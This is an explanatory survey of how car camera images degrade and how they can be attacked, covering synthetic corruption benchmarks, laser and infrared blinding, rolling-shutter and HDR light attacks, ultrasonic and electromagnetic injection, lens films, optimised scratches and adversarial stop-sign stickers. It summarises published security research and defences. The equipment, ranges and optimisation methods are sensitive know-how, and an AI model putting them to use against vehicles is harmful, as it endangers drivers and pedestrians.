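Researchers usually simulate a dirty or damaged camera by corrupting clean images with software, which lets them compare the same street with and without the damage. Ceccarelli and Secci pasted transparent pictures of dirt, scratches, ice and condensation over photographs, and set chosen pixels to black. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) models water more physically. It blurs the image with a pattern derived from droplets, rotates and scales that pattern at random, and adds droplets on top, at three strengths.

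*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026), a dataset from May 2026, extends the approach to video. Aher recorded drives in Michigan on two days in April with an action camera behind the windscreen. The clean set consists of ten clips of 128 frames, about 4.3 seconds each, in which software has blurred faces and number plates. A program applies 12 corruptions to each clip at five strengths, producing 600 corrupted clips. Four corruptions imitate weather and light (fog, rain, snow, glare), four imitate optical problems (motion blur, defocus, an obstructed lens, low light), and four imitate problems in the sensor and its processing (sensor noise, overexposure, underexposure, JPEG compression). The weakest setting is barely perceptible, and the strongest substantially hides the scene or makes the image hard to read. Every corrupted frame lines up pixel for pixel with its clean original, and the dataset includes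 the settings, so anyone can recreate a corrupted clip.

Each clip also has a health score between 0 and 1, which the program calculates from the chosen corruption strength. The score therefore falls steadily as the corruption gets stronger, but it doesn't measure how much the damage impairs driving. When a baseline network estimated the score from the video, its estimates had a correlation of only 0.34 with the actual scores. For sensor noise the correlation was slightly negative, and the network rated two normal night clips as less healthy than many corrupted ones.

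The "clean" clips already contain real noise, particularly the three night scenes. Aher's program adds its sensor noise after a consumer camera's processing and video compression. It also applies one corruption at a time, whereas real rain tends to come with a wet lens and poor light.

### How realistic synthetic corruption is

The sensor noise in DRIVE-C is Gaussian, meaning the errors follow a bell curve. This is a fair approximation for raw images in good light. Konnik and Welsh accept it for shot noise above about 1,000 photons, but not in low light, where noise matters most. It fits finished images less well, because the ISP has already stretched, clipped and sharpened the noise along with the picture.

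*Modeling sRGB Camera Noise with Normalizing Flows* (Kousha, Maleky and colleagues, 2022) compared synthetic noise with real noise, using pairs of noisy and clean photographs from five smartphones. It measured the difference by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Plain Gaussian noise scored 0.091. Letting the noise depend on brightness, as it does in a raw image, lowered the score only to 0.088, while a model trained on real examples scored 0.044. By this measure, Gaussian noise is about twice as far from real noise as the trained model's noise is, although a car's ISP may alter noise differently from the simplified software used for these phone images.

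*RAW-Adapter* (2025) introduces a benchmark that corrupts raw sensor data, so that the noise passes through later processing as real noise would. Most earlier benchmarks corrupted finished images. The new approach leaves out faults that arise in the image signal processor (ISP) itself.

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison for weather. The researchers tested networks that label every pixel as road, car, person and so on, all trained on the same set of clear street images. They scored the networks on 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, then checked whether networks that did well on one set did well on the other.

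| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall. That is reasonable for choosing between networks, but the fog and night rows are serious exceptions. The correlation of 0.349 for fog means that synthetic fog scores account for only about 12 percent of the variation between networks in real fog. Synthetic frost, a semi-transparent picture of ice laid over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. A realistic appearance was not much of a guide either, since synthetic snow gave the best match even though it looked different from real snow to a human eye.

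Correlation also doesn't measure the size of the loss. If synthetic fog halved every network's score and real fog cut it by a tenth, the two sets of scores would correlate perfectly. A benchmark can therefore rank networks correctly and still give a badly wrong estimate of how often they fail on the road.

Driving simulators can produce images that are too good. In *Validating Camera Sensor Models for Virtual Testing of Vision Systems*, Ulreich, Funk Drechsler and colleagues (2026) photographed a pedestrian dummy at 5 to 100 metres and recreated the scene in CARLA, a widely used simulator. A detector was more confident on images from CARLA's default camera than on those from the real one. A camera model matched to the real camera's contrast and response to light reduced the difference. Simulators also omit realistic lens flaws, which Jakab, Barthel and colleagues (2025) aim to add in *SOLAS*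 by tracing rays through a virtual lens.

Some inaccuracies in simulated camera images probably matter little. In *SS-SFR* (2024), blur halved the measured sharpness of simulated street scenes, but the performance of three object detectors changed by less than 2 percent. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) found that colour, scene and location had far more influence than small local artefacts, and that exposure and white balance could cause large-scale changes of this kind. A simulator with slightly wrong grain may therefore be more useful than one with the wrong exposure.

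The most reliable way to get realistic image corruption is to photograph it. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes 202,000 images made by recapturing 2,000 originals with a real camera under varied light and settings, and reports that existing digital alterations don't cover the resulting changes. These were general images, not street scenes. For cars, TechWorks' *Sim4CAMSens project final report* (2026) describes a British project, completed in June 2025, that measured how noise factors affect cameras, radar and lidar in laboratories, in the field and on proving grounds to build better sensor models. Comparable measurements for cameras with years of scratches, haze and worn electronics are harder to find, so simulations of slow ageing are based on weaker evidence than simulations of snow.

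## How an attacker can disturb the camera during capture

Wear, dirt and bad light corrupt an image regardless of what is in it, but an attacker can choose when the corruption happens and sometimes where in the picture it appears. Researchers have interfered with capture using light, sound, electromagnetic signals and altered lenses. In each case, the false values mix with the real ones before the image is finished.

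### Blinding with visible light

The simplest method is to shine a strong light into the lens. A camera adjusts to bright scenes by shortening the exposure and lowering the gain (signal amplification). If a lamp triggers that adjustment at night, everything else in the picture gets darker. In the earlier night example, the pedestrian's coat gave 50 electrons per pixel and an SNR of about 6. With a tenth of the exposure, it gives 5 electrons and an SNR of 1.3, so the coat nearly disappears into the noise even if the lamp covers only a small part of the picture. If the light is too strong even for the camera's shortest exposure and lowest gain, pixels saturate and part or all of the image goes white.

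In an early test in 2015, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues aimed several light sources at a Mobileye camera, a windscreen-mounted unit that warns the driver but doesn't steer or brake (*Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*). A red laser worked best and hid a checkerboard placed behind it from the camera, which the researchers classed as partial blinding. Their equipment cost less than 60 dollars.

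The tests took place in a laboratory, with the light between 50 centimetres and 2 metres from the camera. The brighter of the two rooms had 250 lux, about the level of ordinary indoor lighting, while even an overcast day usually provides thousands. Light from a spreading source weakens with the square of the distance, so an attacker who succeeds at 2 metres needs about 300 times as much light at 35 metres. A laser spreads far less, but the attacker has to keep its narrow beam on a small, moving lens. Petit and colleagues suggest mounting the source on another vehicle, which could stay at a fixed distance from its target.

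Later work tested the attack on a moving vehicle. *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a laser blinding the depth camera of a QCar, a miniature research car, while it drove itself. The aim was to degrade obstacle detection and braking, and to collect data for a system that recognises such attacks. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier laser attacks on cameras were difficult to use in real time because they needed constant adjustment.

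Software can also easily recognise a white image as a fault. But detection doesn't always defeat the attack, because one motive Petit and colleagues list is to force the car into its minimal risk condition, the safe state (such as a stop at the roadside) that it enters when it can't drive reliably. An attacker with that motive succeeds if the car correctly detects the attack and stops.

Flashing lights can also disturb cameras when there is no attacker. *PaniCar* (2025) studies how emergency vehicle lights affect driver-assistance cameras. It also repeats an earlier review's caution that an error in one AI component doesn't necessarily lead to a collision. That caution applies to most of the experiments below.

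### Infrared light

Blinding a camera with a visible lamp is easy to notice. People can't see infrared light, but typical CMOS sensors respond to it up to wavelengths of about 1,000 nanometres. The chip has no separate colour filter for infrared, so the camera records it as red, purple or magenta, depending on the sensor, according to *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026). In that paper, an infrared display makes a network misread traffic signs.

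An attacker can shine light onto a road sign instead of pointing the source at the car. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) describes doing this with invisible near-infrared patterns, which the camera picks up in the reflected light. The researchers tested two cameras, then drove past an altered sign outdoors with the camera at the height of a rear-view mirror. Success varied somewhat with the car's path. In tests at fixed positions, it also dropped at some distances and angles, where the light source's own reflection became more prominent on the sign.

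The attack requires a camera without an infrared filter. Most ordinary colour cameras have this filter, which blocks infrared light before it reaches the sensor. Some car cameras omit it because infrared light can improve night vision, so the risk depends on the camera model and can't be determined from tests of sensor chips alone.

A second kind of sensor would normally expose a false object that only the camera detects. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* digitally simulates an attack that gets around this by combining infrared light with false lidar returns, so that both sensors detect the same false object. On a real road, the attacker would have to keep the two deceptions aligned as the car moved.

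### Light timed to the rolling shutter

A lamp can do more precise damage if its brightness changes while a rolling shutter is reading the image row by row. Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, model the result as a sum of two pictures:

$$I(x,y) = I_{\text{amb}}(x,y) + g(y)\, I_{\text{sig}}(x,y)$$

Here *I*<sub>amb</sub> is the image under ordinary light, *I*<sub>sig</sub> is the image lit only by the attacker's lamp at full output, and *g(y)* is the lamp's average output, from 0 to 1, while the camera exposes row *y*. Rows that the camera exposes while the lamp is on form bright bands.

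The exposure time limits how sharp the bands can be. Suppose a sensor reads 720 rows in 20 milliseconds, or one row every 28 microseconds. With an exposure of 1 millisecond, the edge of a band spreads over 36 rows, about half the height of the pedestrian at 35 metres. With an exposure of 10 milliseconds, it spreads over 360 rows, half the picture, and narrow bands vanish. Cameras use short exposures in bright conditions, but daylight then overwhelms the attacker's lamp. At night the lamp dominates, but the exposures are long. A laser aimed straight at the lens can avoid this problem because it is bright enough to show up even in a short exposure.

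In *They See Me Rollin'*, Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021) tested the direct approach on seven CMOS cameras. With suitable timing, the bands hid up to 75 percent of the objects that leading detectors otherwise found. The cameras ranged from cheap household devices to surveillance models, so the figure shows how detectors respond to the bands but is weak evidence about any particular car.

A more specific attack followed in *Rolling Colors* (2022), in which Yan, Xu and colleagues used a laser to lay a coloured band over a traffic light in the image. Their highest success rates were 86 percent for making the recognition software classify green as red, and 30 percent for red as green, the more dangerous error. They also reported causing errors in consecutive frames on a moving vehicle from more than 40 metres away, by far the longest range of the attacks described here.

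However, the bands tend to drift. If the lamp's and camera's cycles differ by 0.1 percent, a band moves about one row per frame, or 36 rows per second at 30 frames per second. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), which describes an attack that lights the sign instead of the lens, treats this drift as the main obstacle. An attacker who wants the car to act on the wrong sign has to keep the error the same for many frames, because a sign that the network classifies differently from frame to frame may look like a malfunction and cause the car to hand over to the driver or stop.

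A global shutter prevents this method from working because every row gets the same light. It doesn't help if the camera combines several exposures that get different amounts of light.

### FLASH: making one HDR image disagree with itself

Domeke and colleagues' FLASH attack targets HDR cameras that take their exposures in sequence. A pulse of light that falls mainly in one exposure makes that exposure record a different scene from the others. A brief pulse at a random moment is most likely to hit the longest exposure, which in one commercial design lasts about 60 times as long as the shortest.

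The surprising part is that added light can make the final picture darker. Many HDR systems divide each exposure's pixel value by its exposure time, which gives an estimate of the scene's brightness, and take a weighted average. If exposure *k* receives extra light *E<sub>f</sub>*, the estimate *Ê* becomes

$$\hat{E}' = \hat{E} + \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j} E_f$$

where the *w*'s are the weights. Take three exposures with equal weights and a pulse that adds six times the scene's true brightness to one of them. The average comes out at three times the true value. Tone mapping may then compress the picture as though the whole scene were that bright, and the real objects end up dark.

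The image can also darken when the software works as intended. If the pulse saturates the long exposure, the software may discard that exposure and rely on the short ones, which at night contain hardly any signal from an unlit pedestrian.

Domeke and colleagues tested seven cameras indoors in low light, with the light source 2 metres away, and an eighth in a parked car. They compared FLASH with a steady light of matched strength and with light that flashed at random frequencies. They counted a frame as extremely darkened if its brightness was at least 80 percent lower than in the comparison recording.

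| Camera | Extreme darkening against steady light | Against random flashing | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% | Dark frames that come and go |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% | Whole picture goes dark |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% | Occasional dark frames |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (HDR off) | 1.0% | 6.3% | Mixed |
| Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% | Brightening |
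| Kodak PixPro FZ45 | 0% | 0% | Mostly brightening |
| onn Indoor Camera | 0% | 0% | Local loss of contrast |

The percentages compare FLASH with a steady light that also lit up the room. On the Wyze, a home security camera, the median brightness was 11.2 with no added light, 68.2 under steady light and 9.0 under FLASH. Most of the drop therefore came from losing the light the lamp would normally have added, and the picture was only about 20 percent darker than with no lamp. Any darkening is still odd for a camera with a light shining into it. The Wyze also switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp in all 10 FLASH trials, and in none of the 20 trials with the other two kinds of light.

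The iPhone's dark frames came between bright ones, and its median frame was brighter under FLASH than under steady light. Even with HDR off, the Raspberry Pi HQ Camera lost at least half its brightness in 27 percent of frames, compared with the steady-light recording. Strong pulsed light can evidently disturb a camera that isn't using HDR too, so the evidence that HDR fusion is responsible is mainly the more extreme drops in brightness on the iPhone and the Wyze. Domeke and colleagues couldn't inspect the software in either product.

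The test closest to real driving used a comma 3X, a device that runs the open-source driver-assistance software openpilot. The car was parked, and the source stood 3 metres directly in front of the camera. In 23.0 percent of frames, the part of the image containing a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with its background, relative to the noise, fell by 90.8 percent. In the median frame, however, the cone was brighter than normal. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian got brighter throughout, and the image with the pedestrian also had glare and a dark horizontal band elsewhere.

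Openpilot's display normally showed a green path on the empty road and a red one when an object was in the way, but under FLASH it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues didn't have access to the software's internal decisions, so they can't say whether it failed to detect the objects. They also didn't measure braking or steering.

The effect weakens quickly with distance and in daylight. In simulation it fell off sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime scenes the brightness changed by less than about 8 percent even at the closest settings. The iPhone's median brightness rose by 61 units on a 255-level scale with the source at 2 metres and by 13 at 8 metres. Turning the source 30 degrees away from the camera weakened the effect about as much as this increase in distance. The attacker needs a clear line of sight but doesn't need to know the camera's exact timing, provided the pulses fall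 unevenly across the exposures. Sensors that capture bright and dark areas simultaneously leave no gap between exposures for this attack to exploit.

Domeke and colleagues also built a defence that compares the brightness of each exposure with a recent or clean reference and drops the one that doesn't match before merging. It rejected all 756 corrupted exposures and no clean ones, and reduced the typical brightness error from 60.46 to 12.60 percent.

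This result is promising, but the case was easy because the exposures were synthetic, the scenes were all at night, and the corruption was always in the longest of three exposures. A tunnel exit or a passing headlight also makes exposures disagree, and the defence might then discard useful information. The prototype's unoptimised code added 109 milliseconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 metres. Cameras could also vary their exposure timing slightly to make the pulses harder to time, but Domeke and colleagues didn't test this.

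### Sound and image stabilisers

Some cameras contain a gyroscope, a sensor that measures rotation, so that a stabiliser can shift the lens or the picture to cancel out shaking. The gyroscope relies on a tiny vibrating structure. Sound at the right pitch disturbs its vibration, so the sensor registers a rotation that isn't happening. The stabiliser then compensates for this false rotation and blurs a picture that would have been sharp.

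The length of the blur in pixels is roughly

$$b \approx f\,\omega\,t$$

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *ω* the false rotation in radians per second and *t* the exposure time. For the 1,370-pixel example camera, a false reading of 10 degrees a second smears the image by 8 pixels during a 33-millisecond exposure, which is 40 percent of the pedestrian's width. At 11 milliseconds the smear is under 3 pixels. Long night-time exposures therefore make the blur worse.

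Ji and colleagues demonstrated the attack in 2021, under the name Poltergeist, and showed that the blur could make detectors miss objects, report objects that weren't there or confuse one kind with another. In a review of the field, Liao and colleagues describe the damage to detection as severe. Zhu and colleagues extended the attack in 2023 with a printed patch that misleads the network only while sound is disturbing the camera.

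The attack may not work on a car camera bolted firmly to the windscreen, which may have no stabiliser for the sound to disturb. Glass and distance also weaken ultrasound, and different gyroscopes respond to different pitches. There is little follow-up work on production cars, so Poltergeist is better evidence about stabilised cameras in general than about the cars now on the road.

### Electromagnetic injection

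A camera's circuits can act like a radio aerial and pick up unwanted signals. In 2022, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic used this effect to alter images from CCD sensors, an older design than CMOS. In 2023, Jiang and colleagues found that the data link carrying the image from the sensor to the next processing stage is also vulnerable. An attacker can introduce interference there without touching the wiring.

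The camera sends each row of pixels as a packet of data. In the Bayer pattern, rows of red and green pixels alternate with rows of green and blue ones. If interference destroys one packet, the rows below it move up by one place, and the software treats their green values as red or blue, and vice versa, until another lost row restores the order. The picture then contains strips in false colours, with the shapes inside them still roughly in place.

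Liao and colleagues simulated the strips because real attacks require expensive equipment. To check their method, they imitated an existing set of 300 attacked images, made by photographing 100 pictures at three levels of interference. The losses for 12 object detectors didn't differ significantly between real and simulated strips, but with so few detectors, a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

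They then added strips to ordinary driving photographs and tested three networks that detect vehicles and mark the drivable part of the road. The results for one, YOLOP, are typical.

| Simulated attack | Detection, city streets | Detection, highways | Drivable road, city streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.915 |
| Mild, 1 to 6 strips | 0.683 | 0.575 | 0.896 |
| Moderate, 7 to 12 strips | 0.489 | 0.347 | 0.852 |
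| Severe, 13 to 20 strips | 0.307 | 0.212 | 0.805 |

A severe attack cut the detection score by more than half but the road score by only about an eighth. Large areas of tarmac probably remain recognisable between the strips, while a single strip can completely cover a distant car. That might also explain why losses were heavier on highways, where vehicles are often farther away. Rain made little consistent difference.

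Jiang and colleagues showed that a device the size of a credit card, placed close to the camera, could trigger the attack while a car was operating. The main practical difficulty is getting the device that close. The large set of detection scores comes from simulated strips on still photographs, so we can't tell from it how long the strips would hide a particular car, or whether a tracker would keep following the car through the missed detections.

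### Films and scratches on the lens

An attacker who is briefly alone with the car can redirect the light entering the camera, using a film that bends it through a fixed angle. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues did this and call it a perspective-shift attack in their abstract in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026). The picture stays clear, but the camera in effect points in a different direction from the one the software assumes.

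They tested shifts of 20 degrees in the laboratory and on a full-size research vehicle. At that angle, a pedestrian 35 metres straight ahead appears almost 13 metres to one side, which might well be on the pavement. The shift badly disrupted lane detection and could lead a car into the opposite lane. The object detector's confidence hardly changed, because the pedestrian was still clear in the image. A safety check based on confidence scores or image sharpness would therefore probably miss the shift.

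The film also works on lidar, so a second sensor offers less protection if the attacker can cover both. The image from a camera with an overlapping view and no film should not match the shifted image. Calipari and colleagues propose looking for such inconsistencies and for optical traces of the film. Laskov (2026), in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches*, points out that someone has to stick the film on by hand, but the sensors are within reach from outside the car and owners seldom inspect them.

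Scratches are harder to recognise as sabotage. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, calculated scratch patterns that look like ordinary wear and have almost no effect until a bright, compact light shines through them. The scratch is too close to the lens to be in focus, so it spreads that light into a long streak. If the light comes from another car's headlights, the streak moves with that car in the image. The streak alters the edges, highlights and contrast that networks rely on to estimate distance from a single camera.

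On recorded street scenes with simulated streaks, the networks placed vehicles up to 32 percent too close or 36 percent too far away. At those extremes, a car 35 metres ahead would be placed at 24 or 48 metres. He and colleagues then filmed a white SUV with two cameras, one above the other, with a clean cover on one and a scratched cover on the other. The scratched view produced depth errors well beyond the normal fluctuation, with both acrylic and glass covers. The SUV drove towards the cameras in some tests, but the cameras stood still.

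Printed stickers on the lens can also mislead a network, but they mark every frame, and anyone who finds one will wonder why it is there. A scratch is less suspicious because it could be accidental. Gravel could in principle leave a harmful pattern too, but these scratches were optimised, and the results don't show how often random ones cause errors of this size.

### Comparing the methods

The methods differ most in how close the attacker must be and how much control over timing they need. The ranges below are those researchers tested or reported, not physical maximums.

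| Method | Range | Equipment | Need for timing | What a bystander might notice | Test with movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible blinding | Up to 2 m in the 2015 tests | Lamp or laser | None, but continuous aim | A strong light | Miniature research car |
| Infrared on a sign | Source near the sign | Infrared light or display | None for a steady pattern | No visible light | Camera driven past the sign |
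| Rolling-shutter light | More than 40 m | Modulated lamp or laser | Precise | A seemingly steady light | Moving vehicle |
| FLASH | 2 to 8 m | Pulsed lamp | Approximate | A bright light | None, car parked |
| Sound | Short, and weaker through glass | Ultrasonic source | Pitch must suit the gyroscope | Usually nothing | Little evidence from cars |
| Electromagnetic injection | Close to the camera | Small transmitter | Must coincide with data transfer | A small device, if anything | Shown on an operating car |
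| Film | Contact | Light-bending film | None | Film, on close inspection | Fitted to a research vehicle |
| Scratch | Contact | Altered lens or cover | None, but needs a bright light | Apparent wear | Target moved, cameras didn't |

Short range limits an attacker more on the road than in a laboratory. A car at 50 km/h covers the last 8 metres before a roadside lamp in under 0.6 seconds, or about 17 frames, while the lamp's angle to the camera changes rapidly. The car in the opening example could still recover from a detection failure only slightly shorter than that, at half a second. An attacker in a vehicle ahead has more time but must stay in front of the target, in view of its other cameras.

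A film or a scratch stays with the car, so an attacker who has access to it once can affect every later journey. However, the attacker can't choose when the attack takes effect. A film is present in every frame and may be discovered before it does any harm, while a scratch depends on another driver's headlights hitting it at the right angle.

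## Patterns placed on signs, roads and vehicles

A printed pattern needs no lamp, loudspeaker or transmitter near the car, so an attacker can put it on a sign, the back of a vehicle or the road and then leave. On the road, it may mislead lane-keeping software. Wherever it is, the pattern has to keep working while its apparent size, angle and lighting change from frame to frame.

As distance increases, a camera loses the fine detail of a pattern first. With the earlier camera's focal length of 1,370 pixels, a stop sign 76 centimetres across is 104 pixels wide at 10 metres and 30 pixels wide at 35 metres. A printed square 1 centimetre wide covers 1.4 pixels at 10 metres and 0.4 at 35 metres. At 35 metres the square blends into its neighbours, so a pattern that depends on such squares can only work close up.

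### The dispute of 2017

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car's changing view would defeat these patterns. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs using three standard white-box attacks on YOLO, a widely used object detector. They printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, equivalent to seeing a full-size sign from a few metres away.

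At half a metre, the most effective attack cut the detection rate from 65 percent for unaltered printouts to 29 percent. At 1.5 metres the rates were 28 and 27 percent, so the attack had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. In one run, the detector mistook an altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in the rest. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over recent frames would still stop.

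The 1.5-metre result is weaker than it looks, because the detector already missed 72 percent of the unaltered signs, leaving few for an attack to hide. Greater distance didn't always help the detector either. Under one attack, designed against a sign classifier, it still made 70 percent of its normal detections at half a metre but only 23 percent at 1.5 metres, probably because the attack's pattern was coarser. Lu and colleagues left open whether anyone could make a pattern that worked from most viewpoints, and wrote that if not, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

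An answer came about a week later. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) conceded that ordinary adversarial images are fragile, and gave an example that a zoom of 0.2 percent could upset. But it also presented images that kept fooling a classifier across a range of scales and viewpoints. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, set out the method, which they call expectation over transformation. It searches for a pattern that works on average over many random views:

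$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y^{*} \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\, t(x)\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is the original image or surface and *x′* the altered one. *T* is a collection of transformations, such as rotations and changes of distance, lighting and camera noise, and *t* is one of them drawn at random. *P* is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label *y\**. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original in that view, and *λ* sets how much that difference counts against the pattern. The algorithm draws a batch of random views, finds a small change to the pattern that would improve the average, makes it and repeats.

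The logarithm penalizes failures heavily. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 at one distance and 0.01 at nine others, while a second pattern gives it 0.8 at all ten. The average logarithm is −4.15 for the first and −0.22 for the second, so the second pattern scores much higher in the search, even though the first is better at its best distance.

Athalye and colleagues tested the method on 3D-printed objects. They made a turtle with a shell pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle, and photographed it from 100 viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong object in 16 and a turtle in 2. They also made a baseball designed to be labelled an espresso. The classifier labelled it an espresso in 59 photographs and a baseball in 10.

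This showed that a pattern can survive changes of angle, light and camera noise. It was much less informative about cars, because the distances used in designing the objects varied by a factor of only 1.2, whereas a sign grows sevenfold in the image as a car approaches from 35 metres to 5. Athalye and colleagues note that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger, more visible change, and that the method guarantees nothing outside the chosen range. They also attacked a classifier, which only has to name an object, rather than a detector, which must find it first.

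Three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, helped to close that gap in December 2017. Their paper, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, reported physical objects that fooled two standard detectors, including YOLO, although the method needed large perturbations.

### Stickers on a stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to real road signs. Their method, RP₂, also optimises over many views, but it combines simulated changes with photographs of real signs at different distances and angles, because simulation can miss physical effects. A mask confines the changes to chosen parts of the sign, and another term in the optimisation penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce.

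The best-known attack uses black and white stickers that resemble graffiti or abstract art. A driver may see them and think nothing of it. Eykholt and colleagues point out that a change too faint for the camera to register can't work, which limits how subtle a physical attack can be.

They photographed the stickered stop sign from 15 positions, between 1.5 and 12 metres away and up to 60 degrees to the side. A classifier trained on American signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph. They then filmed the sign from a car travelling at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and the classifier made the same error in 84.8 percent of the sampled frames. A majority vote over those frames would have chosen the wrong sign, so the safeguard Lu and colleagues proposed would have failed.

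However, Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves and knew its internals. They also cropped each image around the sign by hand, so the software didn't have to find it. When they cropped less carefully, the share of images given the intended wrong label fell to 70 percent, although 90 percent were still misclassified. A commercial car has to find the sign itself, using software the attacker probably hasn't seen.

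### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, in which altered speed-limit signs consistently misled the system in real driving. This result covers only one system, so it doesn't show how common the weakness is.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They chose the cars from the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson, but don't say which four they used. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, which makes five pairings of car and sign type.

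The researchers recreated three published attacks designed to hide a sign from the software: RP₂, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). They optimised each attack against two publicly available detectors and tested the resulting patterns on the cars three times each. All four cars recognised every unaltered sign. Only two of the 30 combinations of pattern, car and sign hid the sign, and both worked in all three runs. Both involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67 percent, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks.

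One of the five pairings was reliably vulnerable to two of the six patterns. An attacker who could test the patterns on the same model first would have found one that worked, but one who had to guess would probably have failed. The 6.67 percent is therefore not the share of cars at risk. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least 33.2 percent of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car sold by all five candidate brands, and models within a brand may use different software.

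In the tests, the cars drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. The approach takes 22 seconds at that speed and 3.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so the software had many more chances to recognise the sign than it would at the higher speed. All the tests took place on sunny afternoons, so they don't cover dusk, rain or an altered sign combined with glare. An attack counted as successful if the sign was missing from the car's display when the driver needed it. The tests didn't measure braking.

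### Why one glimpse can be enough

Wang and colleagues found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is gone. They showed a sign to a stationary car for 1 to 3 seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove the car past the spot where the sign had stood. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after 60 seconds, and they cleared it or applied the new speed limit only when they passed that spot. An ordinary object tracker typically keeps an object in memory for less than 3 seconds.

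Memory makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one. To hide a sign, a pattern has to work during the whole approach, because one correct reading is enough for the car to store it. A false sign needs to fool the car only once. If the approach consists of *m* stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack succeeds in each with probability *x*, then

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^{m}, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1 - (1 - x)^{m}$$

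With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, the chance of hiding a sign is 3 percent and the chance of planting one is 97 percent. The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but the same print and light affect all of them, so the real gap is probably smaller.

Wang and colleagues also remeasured the three attacks outdoors, this time against the detectors each was designed for. The table gives the percentage of frames in which the sign stayed hidden and each attack's estimated success against a car with memory.

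| Distance to the sign | RP₂ | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8 | 84.6 | 88.9 |
| 5–10 m | 10.0 | 56.6 | 57.1 |
| 10–15 m | 23.8 | 82.0 | 13.6 |
| 15–20 m | 65.4 | 99.2 | 3.1 |
| 20–25 m | 99.9 | 100 | 47.8 |
| 25–30 m | 100 | 100 | 74.5 |
| Average | 56.8 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Estimated success with memory | 6.6 | 45.1 | 5.2 |

RP₂ hides the sign almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but between 5 and 10 metres the detector finds it in nine frames out of ten. An average over all distances does not show this difference. The effect is reversed for false signs, where SIB's version had an estimated success rate of 64.2 percent against unfamiliar networks, compared with 12.4 percent for hiding a real sign.

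Memory can't fully explain why the production cars resisted the patterns, though. The one car that didn't remember signs resisted all six patterns, and the car that was fooled by two of them remembered signs. Patterns designed against one network often fail on another, as they did in the stereo-depth tests described earlier, which may explain more of the low success rate.

### Triggering a patch from a distance

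If a car remembers signs it has recognised, an attack that hides a sign has to start working before the car first recognises it. The sound-triggered patch of 2023 needed an ultrasonic device within about 7 metres of the car, and the car may already have stored the sign before it came that close to the device.

In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues trigger the patch with a laser instead of sound. The patch is designed to be harmless to passing cars until the laser adds a coloured stripe to one car's rolling-shutter image. Together, the patch and stripe can hide an object, create a false one or change an object's label, depending on the design. The average success rate was 91.9 percent at 50 metres, compared with 59 percent for the sound-triggered patch at 7 metres.

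Light scattering inside the lens was a major obstacle because it changes the stripe differently depending on the laser's angle. Modelling this scatter from real camera frames raised the attack's average success rate from 41.8 to 94.4 percent. Like Athalye and colleagues' method, the attack became reliable only once the researchers included realistic disturbances in the optimisation.

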